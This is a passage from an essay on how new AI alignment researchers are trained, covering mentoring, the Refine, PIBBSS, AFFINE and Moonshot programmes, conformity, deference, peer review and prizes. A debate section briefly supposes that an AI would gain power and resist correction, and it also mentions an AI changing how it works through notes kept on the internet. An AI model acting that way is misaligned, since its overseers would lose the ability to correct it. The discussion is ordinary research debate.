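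A doctorate in an established science probably teaches students to recognise a weak argument or a badly designed experiment, but it can't teach them which alignment problems matter if their supervisor has never thought about the question. They would still need to talk to people in the field about that, though perhaps much less often than a beginner would.

### When AI does the apprentice's work

Apprentices have traditionally paid for their training by doing routine work cheaply. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's mathematical model of what happens when AI can do that work. They assume that apprentices can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the master profits only from what apprentices produce while learning.

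In the model, AI has two opposing effects. It does the simplest tasks almost for free, so apprentices can no longer pay for their training by doing them. It also makes skilled people more productive, so an advanced apprentice is worth more and has more to learn. Training is guaranteed to be worthwhile if a fully trained person with AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times what AI produces alone. If AI alone does £100 of work in a day, a trained person using it would have to produce more than about £272. Below that ratio, training may or may not be worthwhile.

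Teichman's interviews suggest that senior engineers at alignment organisations got more out of AI tools because they could spot badly designed code, while junior ones often accepted it uncritically. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to put more weight when hiring on research taste, which juniors used to develop on the job.

The model fits MATS less well than it fits a law firm, because donors cover the costs and mentors don't depend on cheap labour. Mentors in 2023–24 most often said they had benefited by helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience. Fewer than expected said the programme had advanced their own research. Mentors with such motives won't stop teaching just because AI can run the experiments, but they may take fewer students if an hour directing AI agents advances their research more than an hour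 with a beginner.

Students can also learn from routine work. A student who checks twenty special cases of a mentor's conjecture saves the mentor time and learns what typical examples look like, which is the skill Wentworth found missing in Aysajan. If AI checks the cases instead, the mentor still saves that time and may not notice what the student has failed to learn.

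## Learning from peers in incubators and seminars

A programme that doesn't pair each newcomer with a mentor can admit more people than the field's mentors could take on. Its participants may also be less likely to end up thinking like one particular researcher. Since 2022, several organisers have tried to get these benefits by having newcomers learn from a generalist, from each other or from their own attempts.

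### Refine's search for new agendas

Adam Shimi, a researcher at Conjecture, thought mentoring was one reason conceptual alignment had so few approaches. Students who learn the field from one researcher also absorb that researcher's view of what the problem is, which Conjecture called "ontological commitments". Someone who has learned to picture AI as an agent pursuing a goal, for example, may find it hard to study it as anything else. In 2022 Shimi started Refine, a three-month programme inspired by start-up incubators, to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own.

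Five people took part, from August to October. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know anything about their subject. The other ten weeks followed a loop:

1. A participant proposes an idea and explores it.
2. In discussion with Shimi, they look at what the idea assumes, what is interesting about it and where it fails.
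3. If nobody sees a good way to take the idea further, the participant writes it up and starts on another.
4. Otherwise, the participant pursues the new directions that came out of the discussion.

Shimi was the only mentor. He saw himself as a generalist who could find value and problems in almost any approach, and hoped this would give participants more freedom than a specialist would.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gave the programme 0 out of 5 on its main aim a few weeks after it ended. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and a fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

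Refine did have other benefits. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and met many researchers. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several established researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end. Others were more negative. Some participants had also worked in alignment before they came, so Refine may not deserve much of the credit for their understanding.

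Shimi blamed the low score on who had applied, whom he had selected and what he had taught them. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities that many alignment researchers belong to, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He thought he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist without approaching such people directly.

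He also decided he should have selected more strongly for people who were ready to start independent conceptual work immediately. They would need to want to start as soon as possible, cope with the emotional and financial strain, come up with their own ideas, and learn from their mistakes. Most of the five did well overall, but each needed to improve in at least one of these areas.

The teaching had mostly consisted of discussing two of Shimi's own ideas and giving feedback on participants' proposals. He now thought it should have started with more exercises, an overview of existing research and an early attempt to find gaps in everyone's understanding of the alignment problem. Participants eventually understood the problem well, but until then he had to work to translate their ideas into something relevant to alignment. He is probably right, but starting with an overview of existing research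 conflicts with Refine's original purpose, because participants could easily pick up that research's assumptions.

One critic thought Shimi's measure was too harsh, because one should expect even a very well-run programme to produce few new directions and many variations on old ones. Another would have asked established researchers whether participants were making progress towards something new. These objections are reasonable, because even if each participant had an impressive one-in-ten chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

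It was also early to judge after a few weeks. By October 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, was on the founding team of Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. Tamsin Leake, another of the five, founded Orthogonal to work on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they behave. But Leake wrote in the announcement, *Orthogonal*, that the organisation largely shared the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of the risks from AI, so founding an independent organisation evidently doesn't require a radically different view of the problem.

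Shimi did not run a second cohort. He had come to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires, and he wanted to work on that question himself. He also thought MATS was training conceptual researchers well. He didn't expect MATS to recruit people from very different backgrounds, but he thought another programme, PIBBSS, might.

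### Recruiting from other sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics, biology and philosophy for a three-month summer fellowship. Most fellows get an alignment mentor, so the program is only partly an alternative to mentoring. But fellows usually arrive with several years of research in another science, so they may be less likely to adopt their mentors' views wholesale.

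PIBBSS chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants for its first fellowship, in 2022. In their reflections on that year, the organisers estimated that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress and that the programme had significantly affected what 12 fellows went on to do. Eight of ten mentors who answered a survey said that mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

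Fellows did best on questions close to their own field. About half of the projects on the foundations of minds, agents and complex systems gained momentum, and researchers from other sciences could discuss these in terms they already knew. Projects on how developers train neural networks were harder, and most of the fellows who succeeded at them already knew some machine learning. A biologist who applies evolutionary theory to a neural network first has to work out where the comparison holds. Like Refine, PIBBSS also had difficulty recruiting, and it attracted few people from political theory, law or the other theoretical social sciences.

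In 2023 PIBBSS took 18 fellows and let a handful of them work without a mentor. Nora and Dusan (2024), in *Retrospective*, judged that this had essentially worked and could relieve some of the shortage of mentors. They allowed it only when they were excited about a fellow's proposed direction and had evidence that the fellow could work independently. The typical fellow that year was finishing or had finished a doctorate. This suggests that people who already have research judgment can manage without a mentor, but not that anyone can acquire it that way.

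PIBBSS fellows in the first year had published little by the end, partly because academics tend to save their ideas for papers. PIBBSS responded by asking for three reports during the 2023 programme. Each included a "pre-mortem", in which a fellow imagines that the project has failed and explains why. Fellows also presented their work at a public symposium. Nora and Dusan were much happier with the results, but these fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first group, so the reports may not have caused the improvement.

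By 2024 the fellows were even more senior. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year describes more publication-ready work and more projects on current AI systems. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. PIBBSS also wanted a better balance of technical and theoretical directions in future, although variety had usually been its strength. Mateusz Bagiński, one of that year's fellows, later created a programme that required no research output.

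### A month of peer teaching

Bagiński's programme, AFFINE, brought thirty people to a country house in the Czech Republic from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its organisers thought most training programmes push newcomers towards easier problems by expecting results within months. They argued that in a field that hasn't settled its basic concepts, people can produce results that quickly only by accepting somebody's framing of the problem too early. They also thought good mentors were too scarce, and that having one discourages the independence they wanted in participants.

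AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* describes a seminar in which participants were meant to learn mainly by teaching. They would choose a topic from a list, read and talk about it until they understood it, then explain it to others, usually one at a time. An app collected reading material and showed who was willing to explain each topic. Mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice, but AFFINE reports that most of the learning came from other participants.

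Peer teaching may reduce mismatched salience, because someone who was confused last week may remember what cleared up the confusion. AFFINE's organisers also thought that explaining an idea makes the teacher reorganise it.

The two failed attempts to learn from someone who had never built a laser are a reason for caution about learning from peers. An AFFINE participant who has just learned why a proposal fails can pass on the argument, but may not know whether it also applies to a slightly different proposal. The mentors could help with such cases when they were present.

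Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, raised a related worry before the seminar, in a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). He said the organisers had no model of how to make people good at alignment research. When he had tried to teach it himself, his students kept escaping into something with a clearer path, such as linear algebra or other people's papers. He wanted AFFINE to teach people to notice their confusion and keep going when no next step was obvious.

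Bagiński replied that they were aware of the problem and would put a lot of effort into passing on these skills, though he didn't expect most people to acquire them. He thought participants should begin by learning what others had tried, so they would know which lines of thought predictably fail. This saves time if the judgments about what fails are right. But Mayer's students had studied earlier work as a way to put off thinking for themselves, and an organiser can't easily tell whether someone who is reading is doing the same. Mayer later joined the seminar as a mentor.

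People also disagreed about whom to admit. AFFINE wanted people with strong technical skills who would work well in a team and would want to act if they thought human extinction was likely. Richard Ngo, who also became a mentor there, thought that choosing team players was a bad way to find amazing scientists, and that people motivated by saving the world tend to be worse at open-ended theory. He cared more about clear thinking than technical skill. An organiser known as plex answered that they only wanted to keep out people who would block good conversation, and that a shared seriousness would help create the right atmosphere. Selecting for cooperation is reasonable in a programme where participants teach each other, even if it excludes a few brilliant people.

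### Guessing what the organisers wanted

The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned. Participants didn't believe it, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so they could provide it. AFFINE's explanation is that people are used to being judged everywhere else.

Participants may have had a more specific reason. The organisers had said in the call for applications that, if funding allowed, they would keep about ten of the most promising people on for a year-long fellowship, chosen partly by how well they had worked with others. Anyone who hoped to stay on was therefore competing for a place, whatever the organisers said about output. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had also warned beforehand that planned presentations could create pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented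 a basic question, the obvious answers to it and why none of them was satisfactory.

One participant recalled that, halfway through, the organisers called a mandatory session and told everyone to stop concentrating on work that looked good to others. The organisers say that stating their goal openly finally helped. They wanted ambitious theory, with no empirical work and nothing that anyone could make much progress on in a month. They asked people only to "look in the right type of direction".

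Afterwards, participants filled and refilled the whiteboards instead of reading or writing papers, and the organisers took this as a sign that it had worked. But the organisers had by then said they wanted whiteboards covered in theory. Some participants may have been thinking more freely, while others may just have no longer had to guess what the organisers wanted. Shimi had seen the same difficulty at Refine and tried to assess people only during selection and after the programme, because constant evaluation is corrosive.

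A month later, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend AFFINE and 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. Those who wanted to work in policy or public communication said it had been much more useful to them than events designed for that work.

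A rating of 8.6 shows that participants thought their picture of the problem had changed a lot, but not that it had become more accurate, since someone who swapped one mistaken view for another could give the same score. The organisers wrote that they couldn't measure whether people had learned to think freely, which was what they cared about most.

They plan to run a second seminar in January 2027, with fewer scheduled activities, a clearer statement of purpose and an early introduction to the hardest problems. They also want to offer workshops on skills such as builder/breaker and, despite their doubts about mentoring, to give each participant a mentor to contact for open-ended guidance. According to AFFINE's plan for its next events, they intend to prepare by studying John Wentworth's MATS workshops. Mayer had recommended these as the only serious attempt he knew of to teach such skills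 to a larger group.

### Choosing among 298 applicants

Peer teaching reduces the need for experienced people during a programme, but somebody still has to decide whom to admit. The Moonshot Alignment Program had trouble with admissions in the summer of 2025. Its organisers, a small group called AI-Plans, wanted people to work directly on methods that could align a superintelligence.

*Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* describes a plan for teams of three to five people to spend at least ten hours a week on alignment. Each team would choose a direction, such as the theory of agents or designs based on how brains represent values. Mentors might help some teams, but the teams would mostly organise themselves. In the fourth week, according to AI-Plans' *How is the program structured*, the teams would criticise their own methods and try to break the tests they had built.

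*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a programme that attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with doctorates, but started two weeks late and had only about 15 participants. The lead organiser mostly blames a promise to give the first 300 applicants personal feedback. Even at 15 minutes each, 298 applications would take about 75 hours. The organiser had expected more technical colleagues to do much of this work.

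That proved impossible. To judge whether an applicant was suitable and write something useful to them, a reviewer needed technical knowledge, good communication skills and an understanding of what alignment research requires. They also had to be free for several hours a day and willing to spend that time on applications. Only the lead organiser met all these conditions. Some colleagues may have had the judgment but not the time, so the episode is weaker evidence that judgment is rare than it first appears. It does show that technical skill alone wasn't enough.

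A colleague tried to help by writing software to rank applicants with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates people's strengths from comparisons between pairs. If one applicant has a strength of 3 and another of 1, the model predicts that a reviewer will prefer the first 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75 per cent of the time. The team spent several days fixing and adjusting the software, but reviewing by hand was faster. Even if the software had worked perfectly, it could only have combined reviewers' preferences, and the team was short of people who could judge the applicants.

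The guides to each research area caused a similar delay. The organiser had expected a broad summary to be fairly easy to write, but even the more technical team members had to read a great deal and learn new mathematics first. The organiser planned next time to start with a reading list, ask experienced researchers for help earlier and promise feedback to only the first 50 applicants. One reader suggested simply starting on time and sending the feedback a month after the programme.

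PIBBSS has kept selection manageable by relying on people who know the programme well, including board members, former fellows and mentors. It acknowledges that it would need a more robust system if the fellowship grew. AI-Plans had run hackathons before, but Moonshot was new, so it had no former participants to ask.

### What the programmes can be compared on

| Programme | Length | Selection | Main source of feedback | Evidence of success |
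|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine (2022) | Three months | Five people, chosen mainly for resourcefulness and unusual ideas | One generalist mentor | None of the five met its main aim; all recommended it |
| PIBBSS (2022–24) | About three months | Researchers, mostly from other sciences | Usually an alignment mentor | Organisers' and mentors' opinions, publications, later careers |
| Moonshot (2025) | Five weeks, part-time | About 15 of 298 applicants took part | Teammates, with mentors for some teams | The organiser's own account |
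| AFFINE (2026) | One month | Thirty people, chosen for technical skill, seriousness and cooperation | Other participants, with help from mentors | Participants' ratings |

The programmes differ in too many ways to show which features helped, and none compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. Moonshot provides the least evidence about peer learning, because most of its difficulties came before the teams started.

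Refine looks like a failure compared with AFFINE largely because Shimi set a target specific enough that people could tell if he missed it. Refine's participants were also enthusiastic, and all of them recommended it. AFFINE might have done no better if judged by how many people left with a radically new agenda, though its organisers never expected that from a single month.

Later careers are easier to count than changes in judgment. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a quick analysis of more than 600 people who had completed AI safety fellowships, including PIBBSS, found that about 80 per cent were working in AI safety. The analysis relied partly on AI tools and on a subjective view of which jobs qualified. Leake and Gietelink Oldenziel are both successes by this standard, although Shimi's 2022 count included neither of them.

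## When conformity spreads instead of judgment

Someone can work in AI safety for years without learning to tell good research from bad. They may have learned only which proposals their colleagues dismiss, which words to use and whose side to take. Suppose a mentor tells two students that a panel of five AI debaters is hardly safer than a panel of two. One student understands that AIs trained the same way may share the same fault. The other has only noticed that the mentor dislikes panels. Both will criticise the next panel proposal they see. But if it uses five AIs trained very differently, only the first student will notice that the objection is weaker.

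Unusual cases like this can show whether a student has understood the mentor's reasons, but not whether the reasons are good. Conceptual alignment has no test as clear as whether a laser works, so a student who has absorbed all of a mentor's opinions can look like one with excellent judgment, especially to the mentor.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner described several times when he seemed to have persuaded someone of A, and that A implies B, but they still didn't believe B, which was unpopular. He suspected conformity. But a person who finds B very implausible may also reasonably suspect a mistake in the argument for A, and an observer would find it hard to tell this reasonable doubt from conformity.

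### How reputations can sustain themselves

A critic on LessWrong described how conformity could shape a whole field. Researchers who can't assess alignment work directly may call it good because respected researchers do. Others then become respected by producing similar work and holding similar beliefs. They go on to judge everyone else, so the standard can last whether or not it is good. This resembles the experimenters' regress, except that the circularity is in deciding which researchers to trust rather than which detectors.

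Another critic pointed out that the forums where alignment researchers publish lack the established standards of rigour found in machine learning. Researchers can therefore get ahead by coining terms, using impressive mathematics that yields no useful claim, and winning insiders' approval. The same critic thought idealism might limit this, since most people who believe alignment is the most important problem wouldn't publish something just to advance their careers if it drew attention away from better ideas. But sincere researchers can also spread conformity if they trust the wrong judges.

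One person replied that a field needs some kind of status hierarchy, because people make useful progress partly for the prestige. In their view, status does harm only when it stops matching the value of the work. They thought this had almost certainly happened to some degree, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how much.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of the most prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with shaping their decision to join the field. They may agree with each other because the arguments are good, or because they began with the same writings.

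### Whether evidence breaks the loop

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research explained why bad ideas might survive longer in conceptual alignment work than in biology or physics. Scientists judge ideas partly by their plausibility, their elegance and how well they fit what is already known, and some scientists are much better at this than others. Those with better judgment work out what is going on from hints, then collect more and more direct evidence until the others have to concede. Supporters of plate tectonics, for example, could answer a doubter by going to the Mid-Atlantic Ridge for more data.

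Philosophers can't do this, so in the commenter's view bad philosophical ideas last forever. Worse, it never becomes common knowledge that the people behind them are bad philosophers, and those people can rise and hire others like themselves.

A mathematical model by the economists Akerlof and Michaillat, in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), supports part of this argument. Every scientist in the model belongs to one of two schools. One school describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students in their own school, and a randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Students from the better school tend to do better research, but evaluators slightly favour students from their own school.

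Suppose that unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 55 per cent of candidates from the better school and 50 per cent from the worse one. The evidence is weak, so the gap is small. Now add a bias of 10 per cent. Evaluators from the better school reject their own candidates 10 per cent less often than they otherwise would, and accept the other school's 10 per cent less often. Evaluators from the worse school do the reverse. These numbers are invented, but they follow the model's rules:

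| Chance of tenure | Evaluator from the better school | Evaluator from the worse school |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate from the better school | 59.5% | 50.5% |
| Candidate from the worse school | 45% | 55% |

If a share *s* of the evaluators belongs to the better school, its candidates succeed at a rate of 0.505 + 0.09*s*, and the others at a rate of 0.55 − 0.10*s*. The rates are equal when *s* is about 0.24, so if the better school starts with a smaller share of the tenured scientists than that, it shrinks until it has almost disappeared. Without any bias, it would always win eventually. It would also always win, even with the bias, if the evidence were a little stronger, so that unbiased evaluators accepted 60 per cent of its candidates instead of 55.

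Among other simplifications, the model assumes that scientists never change their minds after training, whereas Christiano lost confidence in his own method, iterated amplification, within about a year. But Akerlof and Michaillat found that the worse school could still win when a committee made the decision, or when the better school trained more students. So a small preference for people who agree with the judge can do lasting damage in a field where nobody can test much.

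Their historical cases make science look worse than the commenter's argument does. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with patients bled later. The death rate was 76 per cent higher among those bled early. A leading medical textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1909, and later editions did so until 1942. Surgeons were also slow to give up radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer. Matched statistics published in 1961 showed that it saved no more lives than much smaller operations, but it still made up 86 per cent of breast cancer surgery in 1968.

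In both cases, doctors advanced by carrying out existing treatments well, not by following the best evidence about them. People therefore reliably abandon bad ideas only if evidence affects who gets promoted. Doctors did eventually abandon both treatments, but it is harder to see what would lead researchers to abandon a mistaken position in a dispute about superintelligence.

### What happens after a leading scientist dies

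The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in biomedicine in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

To define each scientist's subfields without relying on who cited or worked with whom, they used an algorithm that finds articles on similar topics. They applied it to the papers the scientist published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For one paper by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, it found 72 related articles. Across all the scientists, this gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive, choosing stars of similar age and papers from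 the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations.

After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years this increase had offset the decline. The number of articles by non-collaborators that ended up in the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter barely changed.

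Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so these were not old rivals taking over. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas and seldom on the star's papers.

The stars don't seem to have deliberately kept outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the government panels that award grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. The increase was about 13 per cent for stars in the more highly cited half, and only about 4 per cent (not clearly different from zero) for the others.

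This is good evidence that eminent people affect who works on a subject, even in a science with plenty of experiments. It isn't evidence that the stars had been wrong, since the newcomers mostly didn't overturn earlier findings. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total, because they moved from other subjects. Earlier studies had also found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

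It is unclear how far this applies to alignment. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that fields may change more easily when people work alone or in very small groups, as many conceptual researchers do. But alignment researchers know each other well. In the biomedical data, outside work rose by about 7 per cent in subfields where people tended to collaborate in cliques and 14 per cent in the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

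### A dispute about the word "strange"

A student who doesn't want to rely on a mentor can read the original texts, though senior researchers can disagree about what even a plain sentence in them implies. In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that egregious misalignment seemed to him an extreme and somewhat strange failure, which people should be able to avoid whatever the empirical facts turn out to be.

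A commenter said it seemed perfectly natural for an AI to turn against people, since an AI with almost any goal has reason to gain power and resist correction. Yudkowsky called Christiano's description bizarre because he thought they agreed that this was the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that someone at DeepMind who hadn't followed the field might trust Christiano's reassuring, moderate tone and conclude that an AI would turn against people only if its makers added some unusual extra code.

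Another participant defended Christiano by comparing AI to a bridge. Most possible arrangements of steel and concrete would fall down, but it would still be strange for a real bridge to collapse on completion. The answer was that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, whereas nobody could yet do the same for AI.

Christiano said that if he wrote some code and it was now searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel that he had made an avoidable mistake. He said that wildly insecure software may be the default in the same sense, but that people can still avoid writing it. The first commenter found this helpful but thought that "preventable" conveyed very little, since it applies just as well to sitting on a live grenade. Christiano replied that he had meant to claim only preventability, which he didn't think was trivial.

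Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore agreed more than their words suggested. Christiano accepted that the failure might in some sense be the default, and Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that the problem had a solution. They mainly disagreed about how close anyone was to finding one, and about what an inexperienced reader would take from the word "strange". A student who had learned to say "strange" and another who had learned to say "default" could easily argue at length without finding out which points were actually in dispute.

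Researchers' estimates of the danger also differ widely. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, asking how likely an existential catastrophe was. The 44 who replied gave answers ranging from very low to nearly certain. These answers are forecasts, though, and people with the same forecast may still disagree about which research is good.

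### The 2021 conversations

Later that year, MIRI set up a series of written conversations to work through such disagreements. The first, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, began on Discord, a chat service, on 5 September 2021. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, and he and Richard Ngo wrote running summaries. Christiano, Rohin Shah, Ajeya Cotra and several others joined later. MIRI published complete transcripts with very little editing.

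Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could make powerful plans would be dangerous because of what planning involves. Ngo thought AI might become far better than people at understanding the world, and even at alignment research, before it became better at seeking power. They also disagreed about how to reason. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's summary, reports that Yudkowsky defended "recursive self-improvement" and "consequentialism" (roughly, choosing actions for their results) as useful abstractions that apply to the real world. Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. One participant in the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, thought Yudkowsky was distinctive in holding many views about strong regularities.

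Ngo spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's position, so on 25 September he wrote up some positive views of his own, which Yudkowsky could then question. In this write-up, later published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he began by observing that AI had met "grand challenges" such as chess with far less general ability than people had expected.

MIRI's index of the series ends with a November conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky, followed by an open discussion of the outstanding issues. The conversations did not settle the main dispute, but they let readers examine the arguments for themselves. One reader asked why an AI should learn competence from rewards but not good aims, since people could reward both. Another replied that almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, while very few reliably encourage good aims. The first reader thought of how power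 tends to corrupt people, looked for counterexamples, found none that seemed natural, and moved towards Yudkowsky's view. That reader may still be mistaken, but had clearly learned some of the reasoning behind the view.

Another reader challenged a claim that both Ngo and Yudkowsky had accepted, that humans relearn so much in each generation because genes can pass on little knowledge. The reader pointed out that most of the genome is junk, so lack of space can't be the limit. Others brought up the burden of harmful mutations, and Ngo explained what would prove his claim wrong. In a private conversation, nobody else would have been there to object to a claim both men accepted.

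Yudkowsky also asked people to write that he had sketched a hypothetical in a conversation in September 2021, not that his "main scenario" was such-and-such. Calling it his main scenario is a guess about what he believes, and such guesses are often wrong. Reporting what he said instead would help anyone trying not to copy conclusions blindly.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was basically right but argued his case badly. One of them suspected that the field was structurally unable to take his arguments seriously, because many people's jobs and funding depend on those arguments being false. Alex Turner had the opposite complaint, that researchers went along with the views of powerful people in the community and protected untestable theories with words like "pre-paradigmatic". Both may be partly right, but since people can accuse either side of conformity, the accusation doesn't help much to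 decide who is correct.

### Why newcomers should sometimes defer

Deference means adopting a belief because a respected person holds it, without checking the reasons. Everyone has to defer sometimes. *Against EA-Community-Received-Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, points out that decision-makers have neither the time nor, often, the ability to evaluate all technical work themselves. Newcomers to alignment likewise can't test every assumption behind a project before starting it, and a senior researcher's guess about which assumptions are sound is probably better than theirs.

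Deferring to a senior researcher may be best for each newcomer but not for the field. Suppose a senior researcher judges proposals correctly 70 per cent of the time and eleven newcomers each do so 60 per cent of the time. Each newcomer would do better by copying the senior researcher. But if the newcomers judge independently and take a vote, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they all defer. In practice, the newcomers are unlikely to be fully independent, since they read the same posts, and the advantage of voting shrinks as their mistakes become more alike.

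Ignoring earlier work also causes problems. Wentworth complained that people who start from scratch keep arriving at the same few proposals, and they can't improve on the usual objections if they have never heard them. Azoulay and colleagues allow that gatekeeping may help a field in its early stages, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results.

Members of a community can defer too much to each other and too little to outsiders. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* who had once received support from MIRI accused the organization of being something of an echo chamber and of paying too little attention to prior research out of hubris. Telling members of such a group to think for themselves might only make them more confident in ignoring outsiders.

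People can reduce the harm of deferring by keeping track of their own views separately. A student might work on a project because a mentor believes in it, while telling colleagues that they personally think its chances are much lower. The student still benefits from the mentor's experience, and colleagues don't count the mentor's opinion twice. Deliberately producing independent views is harder. Refine tried to do this, but none of its five participants left with a radically new agenda.

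### Finding the crux

Researchers can also try to find the crux of a disagreement, a claim that would change someone's overall view if they changed their mind about it. In December 2022 Christiano did this on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, who was much more pessimistic about alignment.

Christiano expected AI developers to put 5 to 50 per cent of their total investment into alignment, and Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. They were partly disagreeing about which research is any good. Christiano predicted that Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work, and Alfour agreed that this was what he meant.

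Alfour had also misunderstood how Christiano meant to supervise AI. He had asked how a supervising AI could keep up with the tricks of the AI that made the plans. Christiano explained that both would learn from the same data and could be parts of a single model. They ended on Alfour's narrower fear that even a well-aligned system could become part of something larger and unsafe, for instance by keeping notes on the internet that changed how it worked. Christiano agreed in principle that a system with just a pencil and paper could do a kind of thinking that doesn't happen inside the system.

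They still disagreed widely about the risks, but each better understood what the other meant. One conversation can't show how often the method works, though it suggests that people who know a researcher's published work may still be arguing against views the researcher doesn't hold.

### Reviewers from outside

The same forum post on deference argues for prestigious peer review, on the grounds that nearly every academic discipline has adopted it and governments rely on it where they can. Such wide use is a reason to take peer review seriously, but it supports peer review less strongly in conceptual alignment than in most fields. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, evaluation by established scientists allows the worse school to win when evidence is weak.

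LessWrong has had trouble organising review for this reason. *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* reports that many people wanted more review, but shared standards of quality are hard to create in a pre-paradigmatic field. In the discussion of that post, a researcher who had written several technical reviews guessed that the reviews were of little value to anyone except the reviewed posts' authors.

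Some people wanted to include reviewers from the large AI companies and universities, since it would be useful to know if a forum's favourite ideas seemed meaningless elsewhere. Others compared this to letting biologists decide which physics papers to publish. Outsiders are less likely to share the insiders' assumptions, but they may also reject an idea just because it is unfamiliar. Reviewers who explain their verdicts would help readers tell whether an idea was rejected for that reason or because it was flawed.

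*An Alignment Journal* announces a planned peer-reviewed journal that would pay reviewers, credit them for their reviews and have them write a summary of each paper. Payment may attract people who are otherwise too busy. Naming reviewers should discourage careless reviews, although a junior researcher may not want to criticise a famous author in public. It will be hard to tell how well the reviewers pick out good work, because the work itself is hard to judge.

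### Prizes and funders

The LessWrong critic who described how conformity could shape a whole field also suggested competitions in which judges compare how two anonymous proposals handle each safety problem, so that they would have to focus on the arguments rather than on who wrote them. The AI Alignment Prize, an early competition that began in late 2017 and ran for four rounds, rewarded the best recent work, and some people complained that it mostly paid established researchers.

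One reader lost interest because the winners seemed to be people with a certain standing who would have done the work anyway. Another had been discouraged by how polished the winning entries were, and suspected that many others had been too, because the number of entries had fallen by about 30 since the first round. A third looked at the 16 awards and couldn't find a winner who worked full-time on something other than alignment.

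This was not quite right. One winner replied that he had developed his idea in five to ten hours a week of spare time, while doing research on molecule design and finishing his coursework. Another entrant said they probably wouldn't have written their essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. A defender of the prize thought it might take more than a year of reliable payments before promising newcomers put in the effort to compete. If ability is rare, the same few people may also win because their work is the best, so familiar names among the winners don't prove that the judges were favouring friends.

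Readers suggested splitting the prize in two. One part would be for raising the field's prestige, and the other would be for people without funding, with each award reduced by any other support the person had received. One of the organisers concluded that money might do more good if it supported beginners with smaller, gradual rewards and mentoring. That would bring in more people, but somebody would still have to decide which of them were promising.

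Funders can also spread conformity without meaning to. The rationalist community has considerable influence over funding for work on catastrophic AI risk, and one member worried that experienced professionals from outside would adopt its language to win grants without really believing what they said. Funders could not easily fix this by explaining what they wanted, since applicants would then know what to say. The same member had heard of something similar in animal welfare, where groups adopted effective altruists' ideas, with some resentment, as they learned how much of the money effective altruists controlled.

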